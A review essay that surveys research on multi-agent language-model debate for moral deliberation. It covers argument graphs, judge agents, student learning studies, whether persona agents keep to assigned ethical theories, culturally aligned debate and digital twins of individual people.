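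In the debate, each proposal must come with evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. An agent that objects to an argument must quote it, which makes the argument harder to misrepresent. If no agent answers the objection, the system treats it as conceded. The system then builds a graph of all the arguments and works out which proposals survive.

Finally, one or more report engines read the transcript, each through a different value system, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. One report on the market might stress the deaths avoided and another the traders' lost income. The policymaker has to weigh the reports, because the system doesn't combine them into a single score. This means nobody has to set credences for the value systems, which a moral parliament would require.

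KITA AI can also rerun past policy debates. A search module finds only web pages from before the real decision, and the designers check whether the agents reach the same outcome. The underlying model may have learned that outcome in training, so a further test alters the scenario and checks whether the proposals change to match. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no results from either test, name no underlying model and report no study of users. Even a perfect rerun would show only that the agents can predict what governments decided, not that they can point out something a government overlooked.

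### Which arguments survive

The argument graph goes back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. He recorded only which arguments attack which, not their content. An argument falls if a surviving argument attacks it, and survives if all its attackers fall. An argument with no attackers therefore survives.

| Argument | Attacks | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The city should close the market, because it floods | | Survives | Falls |
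| B. The traders would lose their only income | A | Falls | Survives |
| C. The traders could move to the old bus depot | B | Survives | Falls |
| D. The depot floods too | C | | Survives |

When all four arguments are included, nothing attacks D, so D survives and defeats C. B then survives and defeats the proposal to close the market. If nobody mentions that the depot floods, C survives and defeats B, so the proposal survives.

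One late reply can therefore reverse the result. Treating silence as a concession is reasonable when people have had a fair chance to respond. But a language model can nearly always produce some reply, so an objection may go unanswered only because no rounds were left in the debate.

Dung's basic graph also doesn't represent how strong an objection is. The traders' loss of income is serious, but preventing drownings might justify it. In the graph, B either defeats the proposal completely or has no effect on it. An agent could reply that safety matters more than income, and the trader's agent could reply that it doesn't. These two arguments attack each other, and Dung offers several rules for such cases. A cautious rule accepts neither argument. A more permissive one produces two sets of surviving arguments, one for closing the market and one for keeping it open, much like the two sets in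 Liao and colleagues' smart-home case. The permissive rule seems better suited to a system that reports disagreement, because it gives the reader two coherent positions to compare. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues don't specify which rule they use.

### A judge with adjustable values

CHAL, the system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, takes the strength of an objection into account. Its agents differ in what they accept as knowledge and challenge one another's claims. A separate judge agent scores every challenge and reply from 0 to 1, once for logic and once for ethics. The user chooses the ethical framework and how much each score counts. A side wins the exchange if it leads by a set margin, and a defender who loses must weaken the claim.

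Suppose a challenge scores 0.9 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, the reply scores 0.4 and 0.7, and the margin is 0.1.

| What the judge counts | Challenge | Reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 0.90 | 0.40 | Challenge |
| Both equally | 0.70 | 0.55 | Challenge |
| Ethics only | 0.50 | 0.70 | Reply |

In the main experiment, an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist, both running on OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), debated whether free will exists ten times under each setting. The Empiricist dominated when the judge used logic alone or logic and deontology together, because the Supernaturalist's claims did not hold up when challenged as untestable. When the judge used deontology alone, the Supernaturalist came out ahead with similar arguments.

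This shows that the judge's values can decide the debate, but it is an odd test of an ethical setting because whether free will exists is not a moral question. Deontology may favour free will because duties seem to require that people can choose, but that is a reason to hope free will exists, not evidence that it does. The experiment also changed how much weight deontology had but never replaced it with another ethical theory. CHAL's designers did run debates on two moral questions, rights for AI and the genetic modification of future generations, but only once each and with one ethical setting.

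A policymaker could run the same CHAL debate under several settings and see which conclusions recur, much like reading several KITA AI reports. But KITA AI applies its report engines' value systems after the debate ends. In CHAL, the judge's values affect every exchange, so the agents' final positions already exclude claims that did badly under that run's setting.

CHAL also gives each final position a strength, which readers could easily mistake for a probability. By default, it adds up the strengths of the position's claims and divides by the number of claims plus one. Three claims of strength 0.8 each give 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. Adding a fourth claim of strength 0.7 raises this to 3.1 / 5 = 0.62, even though it is the weakest of the four. A higher number may therefore mean only that an agent made more claims.

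### What students gained

People can enjoy a system like this, or feel wiser after using it, without finding any relevant point that they or experts on the subject had missed.

In *Ethics Training Agents*, 45 science and engineering students discussed a contact lens that records its wearer's memories. Each group had three students and three GPT-4o agents. Before and after the discussion, the students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their ratings rose, with effect sizes of 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences (0.8 counts as large).

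The study had no control group, so an hour of discussion without any agents might have had as much effect. The students gave the most credit to two stages in which they listed the people affected and wrote product reviews from those people's point of view. Both stages come from an existing workshop game for human players.

The interviews include a few small discoveries. One student had thought of the people affected only as everyone indirectly involved, until an agent gave the example of a pedestrian walking down the street. Another had mentioned a "data manager" without much thought. When an agent asked what he meant, he explained that such a person could misuse users' private information. But students rated one another above the agents for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence, and complained that the agents accepted almost everything. They still asked the agents 59 of their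 74 questions, partly because questioning a fellow student felt more confrontational. Students may therefore learn less from each other when agents are easy to question.

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) included comparison groups in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*. They asked 22 students whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Each student wrote an answer with reasons, read material from one of four systems, and then answered again. A rubric gave up to 6 points for the range of perspectives, the use of philosophical concepts and the structure of the argument.

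| What the students read | Students | Change in score | Quiz score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single chatbot | 5 | +0.20 | 0.4 |
| A single agent with access to philosophers' texts | 5 | +0.40 | 0.6 |
| Aristotle and Plato against Aquinas and Augustine | 7 | −0.29 | 1.0 |
| Kant and Aquinas against Mill and Bentham | 5 | +2.20 | 2.2 |

The chatbot was DeepSeek-V3, and the other three systems ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Masłowski and Chudziak call the last panel's result an 11-fold improvement. But the chatbot's 0.20 represents a total gain of one point among five students, so even a modest gain in another group would be a large multiple of it. The last panel's students gained 11 points in total, and those who read the single agent with philosophers' texts gained 2. That gap is still large, but the groups are tiny.

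The rubric also favours the panel because it rewards students for using philosophical frameworks, which is easier after reading Kant and Mill argue. Masłowski and Chudziak didn't test the obvious alternative, a single model told to set out the same four positions. Having several agents isn't enough. In a separate test of their other panel, whose members all belong to the virtue tradition, the debates drifted from the trolley problem to faith and reason.

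The single agent with philosophers' texts seems to have changed the most minds, since four of its five students apparently switched their answer. But it defended pulling the lever on Kantian grounds, which Masłowski and Chudziak say contradicts Kant, and none of the students noticed. A change of mind is therefore poor evidence that a reader has learned something.

### Hearing reasons from real people

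The best-controlled of these studies used real people's voices instead of invented personas. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic applicants. They then asked 44 students to draft policies on both questions that would win as much support as possible. GPT-4.1 read each interview and predicted how strongly that person would support each draft. One group of students could click on the interviewees and hear recordings of them explaining their views. The control group saw only the distribution of predicted support.

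Students who heard the recordings rated their understanding of other people at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 in the control group. Their drafts also acknowledged competing concerns more, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6, which had agreed closely with two human coders on a small sample, assigned these scores. The drafts were not clearly more specific or better justified, and both groups ended with about 70% to 75% predicted support. One control participant admitted adding words that would "mask the meaning of the statement itself".

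Some students who heard the recordings described learning something new. One had seen opposition to racism and support for local communities as competing reasons in the hiring debate, then realised that they were compatible, and called this "not a problem I had considered". In questionnaires before and after the task, students were asked to list as many benefits and drawbacks of each policy as they could. Changes in these lists could have shown how common such discoveries were, but Ravi and colleagues don't report them.

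Agora's interviewees never respond to each other, so the study supports showing people the reasons behind the numbers but doesn't show that a debate between agents would add anything.

### Proposals that people prefer

In *Plurals*, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024) measured how appealing a panel's output was. In one experiment, ten GPT-4o agents had personas based on conservative respondents to a US election survey. Each described what it would want from a solar panel company, and a moderator agent turned the answers into a 50-word product description. Twenty real conservatives compared the panel's descriptions with ones GPT-4o had written in a single step, and preferred the panel's in 88% of trials.

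In earlier pilots, when Ashkinaze and colleagues asked only for a company that would appeal to conservatives, the model relied on political identity, for example by making the founder a veteran. Agents with detailed personas mostly asked for practical features. Individual personas may therefore bring out ordinary concerns that a political label hides.

Two further experiments used Claude Sonnet and a stronger baseline, a model told to reason step by step. Three agents with liberal personas criticised a draft, and another agent revised it. Liberal parents preferred the revised charter school drafts in 69% of trials, and liberals preferred the revised homeless shelter drafts in 66%.

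The ten conservatives answered separately, as did the three critics in each of the other two experiments, so the agents never debated. The revised drafts also had an extra round of editing, which a single model could have done by itself. The results support collecting comments from several personas, but not making the personas argue. Appeal is also a doubtful goal for moral deliberation. People may find a shelter proposal more compelling because it leaves out a drawback they ought to know about.

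### The missing comparison

No published study seems to give the same moral case to a panel of models, a single well-prompted model and human experts, and then count the relevant considerations each adds to a reader's own list. Several studies make part of this comparison.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) comes closest in what it measures. It finds that people who read stories by a language model before identifying possible harms themselves cover a broader range of harms, but it doesn't assess whether those harms are plausible or serious. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) compares one agent with several as a reading aid for research papers. The number of agents was not the only difference, because the single agent always came from one fixed field outside the reader's expertise, while the system chose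 the disciplines of the multiple agents dynamically.

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared three deliberation protocols with picking the best of several separate answers, on 270 questions that were not specifically moral. The best separate answer won 82.5% of the time, against 13.8% for the best protocol, which also cost more to run. A fair test of a moral panel should therefore compare it with several models answering independently, as well as with a single model.

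Comparisons with people are even rarer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of language models scored 2.94 out of 4 for discussion quality, compared with 2.98 for citizens at a European deliberative event. But a well-conducted discussion may raise no new points, and those citizens were not experts. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses simulated stakeholders to list the risks of AI systems, and leaves a comparison with workshops of experts and vulnerable people to future work.

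The student and Plurals experiments and Agora's predictions all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might raise more considerations as a panel, but a single newer model might raise just as many.

KITA AI's modules are interchangeable, which would make it convenient for testing whether a panel debate improves on a single prompt. Researchers could keep the scenario and the report format, and replace the debate with one prompt that asks for every affected group and the best objections. Policymakers would write down their own considerations, read one of the two reports, and then mark which points were new to them and important enough to affect the decision. Experts who had seen neither report would write their own list for comparison. If the panel's report mentioned the farmers who supply the market and the single-prompt report did not, that would be evidence in favour of having a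 panel.

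## Whether agents keep to the ethical theory they are given

An agent told to reason as a Kantian may reason as a consequentialist instead, though readers will assume that a panel's Kantian and consequentialist reason differently. In an invented example, a man asks a Kantian agent whether he may tell his sister he is ill to get out of giving a speech at her wedding. The agent replies that he has a duty to be honest and must not lie, because she would find out and never trust him again. The agent mentions duty and reaches the answer most Kantians would, but its reason is the damage the lie would do, which is a consequentialist's reason. A Kantian would object that the lie manipulates her, whether or not she ever finds out.

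Fidelity is how closely an agent's statements and choices match the theory, group or person it speaks for. Fidelity to a theory has three levels. An agent's vocabulary is faithful if the agent uses the theory's terms, and its verdicts are faithful if it picks the options the theory recommends. Its reasoning is faithful if it works from the theory's principles, including in cases unlike any in its prompt or training. The wedding agent is faithful in vocabulary and verdict but not in reasoning, because it would have no objection to the lie if the sister could never find out.

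Some older tests don't test moral reasoning. ETHICS, a 2020 set of moral questions for language models, has separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) argues that these parts test whether a model can follow rules, tell which situation is more pleasant, and recognise character traits, all of which adherents of any of the three theories can do. A rule utilitarian, for example, also follows rules but chooses them for their consequences, and the questions don't cover how rules are chosen. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes models trained on one part each, so the one trained on deontology may have learned only to apply rules.

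### Telling a model to be a Kantian

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, measured reasoning more directly. They had another language model score every answer twice from 0 to 1, once for Kantian deontology and once for act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces. An answer earned points for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it, but not for naming the theory or reaching its verdict.

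The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, small open models released between 2024 and 2026. On eight new dilemmas, an instruction that only named a theory raised that theory's score and lowered its rival's, shifting the gap between them by 0.75 to 1 point in the requested direction. So even small models can change the reasons they give when instructed to, at least in a single answer.

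Xu and Sun also tried steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that a program adds to a model's internal activity in place of an instruction. This failed because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in the same way, and sometimes produced the same answer word for word. Each vector mostly pushed the model to apply some ethical theory, rather than a particular one. In early trials, three vectors raised their own theory's score enough to pass a check, but the rival theory's vector raised that score just as much. A designer who scores a Kantian agent only for Kantianism could likewise mistake a prompt's general effect for a specifically Kantian one.

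In one test in *MoReBench*, 14 larger models, all from 2025, reasoned about 150 cases, each under one of five named theories. A judge model checked their reasoning against criteria written by philosophers. The average score out of 100 was 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which holds that moral rules are the ones self-interested people would agree to.

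The scores behind these averages vary widely between models. For virtue ethics, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. If every agent on a panel ran on a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers could mistake the model's weakness for a weakness of virtue ethics. Part of the gap may come from the method, though. The judge marked the models' thinking instead of their final answers, and companies such as Google usually release only a summary of that thinking.

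### Training a model on a constitution

Designers can also train a theory into a model. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, that complied with almost any request. They wrote four "constitutions", or lists of principles: one consequentialist, one deontological, one virtue-ethical, and one describing an agent that serves human authority. For each constitution, they had a larger model criticise and rewrite Mistral's answers to harmful requests, then trained Mistral on 1,000 examples, half of them these rewrites and half ordinary helpful answers.

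When asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the model refused under all four constitutions. The consequentialist answer cited the harm and the loss of trust at work, the deontological one cited the rule that nobody may use another person merely as a means, and the virtue-ethical one cited the model's own honesty and integrity. The examples therefore taught much the same verdicts with different reasons.

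Del Pinal and colleagues then showed the models 360 statements, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible", and asked whether each was something they would say. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply agreed with the theory behind the statement. Some models had been trained on many kinds of harmful request and others only on requests about harassment.

| Constitution and training requests | Agreement with deontology | Agreement with utilitarianism | Agreement with virtue ethics |
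|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63% | 61% | 93% |
| Consequentialist, mixed | 13% | 82% | 72% |
| Consequentialist, harassment | 32% | 84% | 76% |
| Deontological, mixed | 63% | 16% | 80% |
| Deontological, harassment | 96% | 35% | 89% |
| Virtue-ethical, mixed | 69% | 59% | 90% |
| Virtue-ethical, harassment | 65% | 47% | 95% |

No training example resembled these statements, so what the consequentialist and deontological models learned from their refusals had carried over to general moral claims. This is good evidence that training a model on an ethical theory can do more than make it generally well behaved.

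The effect was uneven, however. Deontological training on mixed requests didn't raise agreement with deontology and only lowered the model's agreement with utilitarianism. A third deontological model, trained on requests for help with illegal acts, agreed with 94% of the deontological statements and 60% of the utilitarian ones. The same constitution thus produced three quite different models, depending on which harmful requests the training used.

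The statements about virtue ethics do little to distinguish the theories, since people of any moral outlook can want to be honest and brave. The judge also treated similar replies differently. The consequentialist and deontological models both answered that they would try to develop courage and patience, each for its own theory's reasons, but the judge counted the consequentialist reply as disagreeing with virtue ethics and the deontological reply as agreeing.

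A larger limitation is that the statements test what a model believes, not what it thinks someone should do in a particular case. The deontological training answers are full of phrases such as "inviolable dignity", and a statement about duty can prompt a model to repeat them. High agreement could therefore come from vocabulary alone.

### Prompting or training

Neither study compares prompting with training while keeping the model and the questions the same. Del Pinal and colleagues could have measured how much the training added by giving the starting model each constitution as a prompt.

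Prompting has practical advantages for a moral panel: critics can read and rewrite a persona, and one underlying model can serve every agent. Training is less transparent and can have side effects. The model trained on mixed requests to serve human authority hedged so often that it agreed with fewer than half of the statements in every category, and with only a third of those about deferring to authority.

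The main argument for training is that a trained view might last longer when other agents argue against it, which is why Van Mulders and colleagues trained their Flemish party agents. Xu and Sun, like Del Pinal and colleagues, asked for single answers with no opponent, so their results don't settle whether trained views last longer. Until someone tests prompted and trained agents against opponents, it makes sense to start with a prompt and consider training if the agents abandon their theories.

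Newer models probably follow a persona more closely than these did, but no published study seems to have measured how well a leading 2026 model keeps to an assigned ethical theory.

### A contradiction rate of 78%

*Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026) reports that models contradicted themselves in up to 78% of comparisons within one ethical theory. The study's prompts did not include an instruction to hold a theory, so this isn't strong evidence that a model can't hold one. Each prompt described a scenario, added a sentence that leaned towards deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and asked, "Is this morally correct?" The study used four scenarios and three wordings for each theory. GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2025 or earlier, answered the prompts. Gemini and human annotators then translated the answers into logical formulas and looked for conflicts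 between pairs.

The 78% figure is seven of nine pairs, all from the deontological wordings of one scenario. In that scenario, someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 deontological pairs conflicted, as did 7 of 36 utilitarian pairs and 3 of 36 virtue-ethical pairs.

The wordings for the dementia case also favor opposite answers. One describes the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama gave much the same answer to both, saying that the situation is complex, the lie may be compassionate, and it depends. Few readers would call these answers contradictory, but the study counts them as a conflict because one makes rightness depend on motives and consequences, while the other calls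 for weighing honesty against harm.

The answers are more useful as examples of reasoning that doesn't match the theory. Llama responded to an argument about duty by saying that rightness depends on "motivations and consequences". Given the argument that library funding would do more good in rural branches than in busy city ones, Llama accepted the utilitarian conclusion but defended it with equality and social justice. The same Llama model separated Kantian from utilitarian reasons when Xu and Sun named the theory in the instruction. A persona description should therefore name its theory.

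### Personas with personalities

Many personas, like the student Hoon Park in *Ethics Training Agents*, include details besides an ethical theory, and these can affect an agent's answers independently of the theory.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) assigned 100 personas to 15 models from 2024 and 2025. The personas were characters rather than ethical theories. Each model answered every question on a 30-item questionnaire ten times, rating from 0 to 5 how much considerations such as fairness, loyalty and purity matter.

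Costa and colleagues calculated each model's susceptibility, which measures how far personas move its answers, and its robustness, which measures how steady its answers are when the persona stays the same. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of a question's average rating across personas, averaged over the questions. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation between repeats with the same persona.

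| Model | Susceptibility | Robustness | Typical spread between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 107.7 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 14.5 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 0.30 |

Personas shifted the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 by about the same amount, but Grok's answers varied about 30 times as much between repeats. A single run of a Grok panel would therefore be weaker evidence about its personas. These figures come from a setting with very little randomness. Costa and colleagues could check the effect of more randomness only for the OpenAI models, whose robustness fell quickly as randomness increased.

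A model can give steady answers without being faithful to its role. If it played every priest as the same caricature, for example, it would be highly robust. Costa and colleagues think robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, because models from the same company had similar scores. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training.

Personality can also affect who wins an argument. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) built 500 personas from age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. Agents with these personas, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, rated 131 quarrels from Reddit on a scale from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are). Politics and personality changed the verdicts most. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the poster most and libertarian-left ones least.

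Pairs that initially disagreed debated for up to five turns. Personas with high openness and agreeableness reached agreement more often. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in those traits were more likely to have kept their original answer. So whether a Kantian wins a debate might depend on whether it was written as stubborn or agreeable. Designers can avoid this by giving every agent the same personality, or by swapping personalities between theories and running the debate again.

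Liu and colleagues found that conscientious personas blamed the author more, and they take this to reflect a more rule-based or deontological outlook. Blame alone can't show that, because a utilitarian might blame the author just as much for the harm done.

An agent's ratings also depend on the role it plays in the story. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when it imagined being the author and 1.82 when it imagined being the other party. Such a shift is reasonable for an agent that represents one side, such as a patient's advocate, but an agent that speaks for an impartial theory should reach the same verdict from either position.

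### Which deontologist

Even a perfectly obedient agent has to follow a particular version of its theory. Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Many later Kantians disagree, and other deontologists hold that the duty to save a life can outweigh the duty to tell the truth. If a designer writes only "you are a deontologist", the underlying model chooses between these views. More detailed instructions make the choice for it. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses an instruction to emphasise moral obligations "regardless of outcomes", which rules out more moderate forms of deontology.

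The deontological constitution in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment combines several versions of deontology. Its first article forbids ever breaking a moral constraint for the sake of good outcomes, while its last article allows exceptions in catastrophes. Another article comes from contractualism, on which a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. An agent could use a different version in each case without ever violating the constitution.

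As a check, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the articles without their labels and compared them with the main ideas in an encyclopedia entry on deontology. Both gave the constitution 10 out of 10. But the entry covers a family of theories, so a mixture of rival versions would score well. Several of the 360 statements, such as one about upholding duties whatever the consequences, express only the strict version. A model that took the exception for catastrophes seriously might reject these statements and appear less deontological.

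People who hold an ethical theory follow it less strictly than these descriptions suggest. A committed Kantian may worry about consequences, make exceptions for her family and be unsure about hard cases. The philosophers who wrote *MoReBench*'s criteria for each theory were told to reason only within that theory, which few of them would do in their own lives. An agent can therefore be faithful to a theory without resembling anyone who believes it. That is fine for a moral parliament, whose delegates represent theories, but a panel that stands in for actual Kantians has to match what those people say. Such a panel faces the same problems as agents that speak for cultures or individuals.

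### Changing one thing at a time

A good test would specify one version of each theory, then vary a case so that only one theory's reasons change. Suppose the Kantian agent is given the view that lying is always wrong, and the man in the wedding case never promised to give a speech.

| Version of the case | Kantian agent | Act-utilitarian agent |
|---|---|---|
| He lies, and his sister will probably find out and be hurt | Objects to the lie | Objects to the hurt |
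| He lies, she will never find out, and everyone has a better evening | Still objects to the lie | Approves |
| He honestly refuses to speak, and she is as hurt as in the first version | Has no lie to object to | Still objects to the hurt |

If a Kantian agent approves of the lie in the second version, it was relying on the lie's consequences, however often it mentions duty. The test should use many cases that don't resemble the examples in the persona, and repeat each one several times. Markers should score every answer against the rival theory as well as the assigned one, as Xu and Sun did. Some runs should include an opponent, since an agent on a panel has to keep to its theory while others argue against it.

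Ordinary readers can't be relied on to mark such a test, because none of Masłowski and Chudziak's students noticed when an agent misused Kant. Model judges are cheap but make mistakes. For *MoReBench*, pairs of human experts marked whether answers met the criteria, and they agreed well (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The best model judge, GPT-5, scored 77 out of 100 for matching the experts' marks.

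Experts can also write poor criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of the philosophers' lists of criteria in *MoReBench* broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote criteria, they covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, covered 81%, so these results are less impressive than they sound, but they still suggest that models can produce a useful first draft.

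Models could draft the marking criteria and mark most of the answers, while specialists in each theory correct the criteria and mark a sample without knowing which persona or model wrote each answer. Each theory needs at least two specialists, preferably from rival branches. If two Kantians disagree about whether an answer is Kantian, the agent shouldn't lose marks for siding with one of them, unless its persona specified the other's version.

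## Agents that speak for cultures, social groups and particular people

Specialists can compare what a Kantian agent says with Kant's writings. When an agent speaks for Egyptians, blind people or one named person, researchers can ask the people themselves. Comparing their answers with the agent's shows how well it predicts their views, but not whether it has any right to speak for them.

### Debates about other countries' manners

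In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents read about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries and judge whether a character's behaviour followed local norms, broke them or did neither. Each prompt included the relevant local rule and an assurance that it was accurate. The agents answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, read the exchange and decided.

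Ki and colleagues gave both agents in a pair the same instructions, so the agents differed only in their underlying models, which were small open models from 2024. They expected models trained on different languages to fill gaps in each other's knowledge. They did not have any agent speak for a country and left national roles to future work.

Across the 21 pairs, single models got 67.0% of the stories right on average. After debating, the individual agents averaged 71.7%, and the final decisions reached 76.3%. So about half of the gain came from the larger model settling disagreements. That model got 79.2% right by itself, more than all but two of the pairs got with its help.

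Every method did best on stories from English-speaking countries. The table gives accuracy for other groups of countries as a percentage of accuracy for English-speaking countries.

| Group of countries | One model without the rule | One model with the rule | Debate with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | 82% | 94% | 95% |
| Orthodox Europe | 83% | 93% | 95% |
| Catholic Europe | 88% | 93% | 96% |
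| Latin America | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| West and South Asia | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Confucian | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Protestant Europe | 97% | 97% | 98% |

Debate narrowed the gap most for Latin America and Catholic Europe, and did not narrow it for the Confucian group. Telling a single model the local rule removed much more of the inequality than debate did, so designers who want a panel to respect other countries' norms should probably start by finding those norms and telling them to the models.

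The stories also have one correct answer per country, so the data leave out views such as that of an Egyptian who finds a rule old-fashioned. This is a bigger limitation for moral questions, on which people in the same country disagree far more than they do about table manners.

### How outsiders imagine a group

Designers often give an agent a social identity in a few words, such as "a blind person". *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares answers from such agents with answers from 3,200 people in the United States. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions while playing 16 identities.

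One of the questions Wang and colleagues put to the four models was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. They used six measures of similarity on each model's answers, for 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me", which sounds like a sighted person's guess about how blindness might affect someone's politics. The problem mostly disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

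The models' answers also varied too little. In 100 replies, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on a scale, fewer than real members of the group did. Models playing non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from someone who uses both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues trace the first problem to the training text, which rarely identifies its author. When a text mentions a blind person, a sighted person may well have written it. They trace the lack of variety to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because a model scores best when its probabilities match how often people write each thing, so a perfectly trained model would produce unusual answers at their true rate. Later training to make models helpful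 and inoffensive may do more to narrow the answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect it as a cause in the GPT models.

Researchers tried two ways to make a model's answers more like those of the people it was asked to represent. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, perhaps because texts include their authors' names more often than their race. No name would identify a person as blind, though. The researchers also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

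A panel that only has to raise considerations may not need personas with social identities. When Wang and colleagues asked for possible harms of an imaginary app and two similar things, personas with random hobbies and pets produced at least as wide a range of answers as personas defined by race, gender or age. On some models, personas defined by star sign also did well. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct responses from each kind of persona, but didn't check whether the extra ideas were good.

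### Building an agent from one person's answers

A digital twin is an agent built from data about one person to answer as that person would. Simulated citizens drawn from census statistics do not represent specific people, so nobody can check their individual answers against a real person's.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers made each agent by giving a language model a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both. They then asked the agent questions that the person had answered separately.

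People don't always agree with themselves, so a perfect match would be too much to expect. When the participants repeated questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Dividing an agent's accuracy by this figure shows how close it comes to the person's own consistency. These are the results from the November 2026 revision of the study:

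| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with both | 72.8% | 92% |
| Open model with extra training | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 85% in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief about the project, is a score of this kind. It seems less impressive beside the 76% for agents given only a few demographic facts. The open model scored 95%, but its training included other participants' answers to the same questions. For a panel debating a new question, there would be no such answers to train on.

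Even a twin that scored 100% wouldn't be interchangeable with the person. People's second answers may differ from their first in either direction, and many of these changes cancel out across a large group. But twins' errors can all be in the same direction, in which case adding more twins would make a panel look more reliable without making it more accurate.

Park and colleagues looked for such errors across whole groups of agents by measuring eight distortions, including too little variety and opinions that line up too neatly with ideology. Using interview and survey data together closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic agents and real people. But this data didn't improve predictions of how people behave in economic games with real money at stake, where the agents remained too rational. This is a warning for simulated moral deliberation, because such games are among the few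 tests of what people do when generosity costs them money.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

The advantage over demographic descriptions can almost disappear when the questions are new. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on their personality, finances, reasoning and background. In an early test, digital twins built from the dataset matched participants' answers 88% as consistently as the participants matched their own, but nobody had compared the twins with simpler agents.

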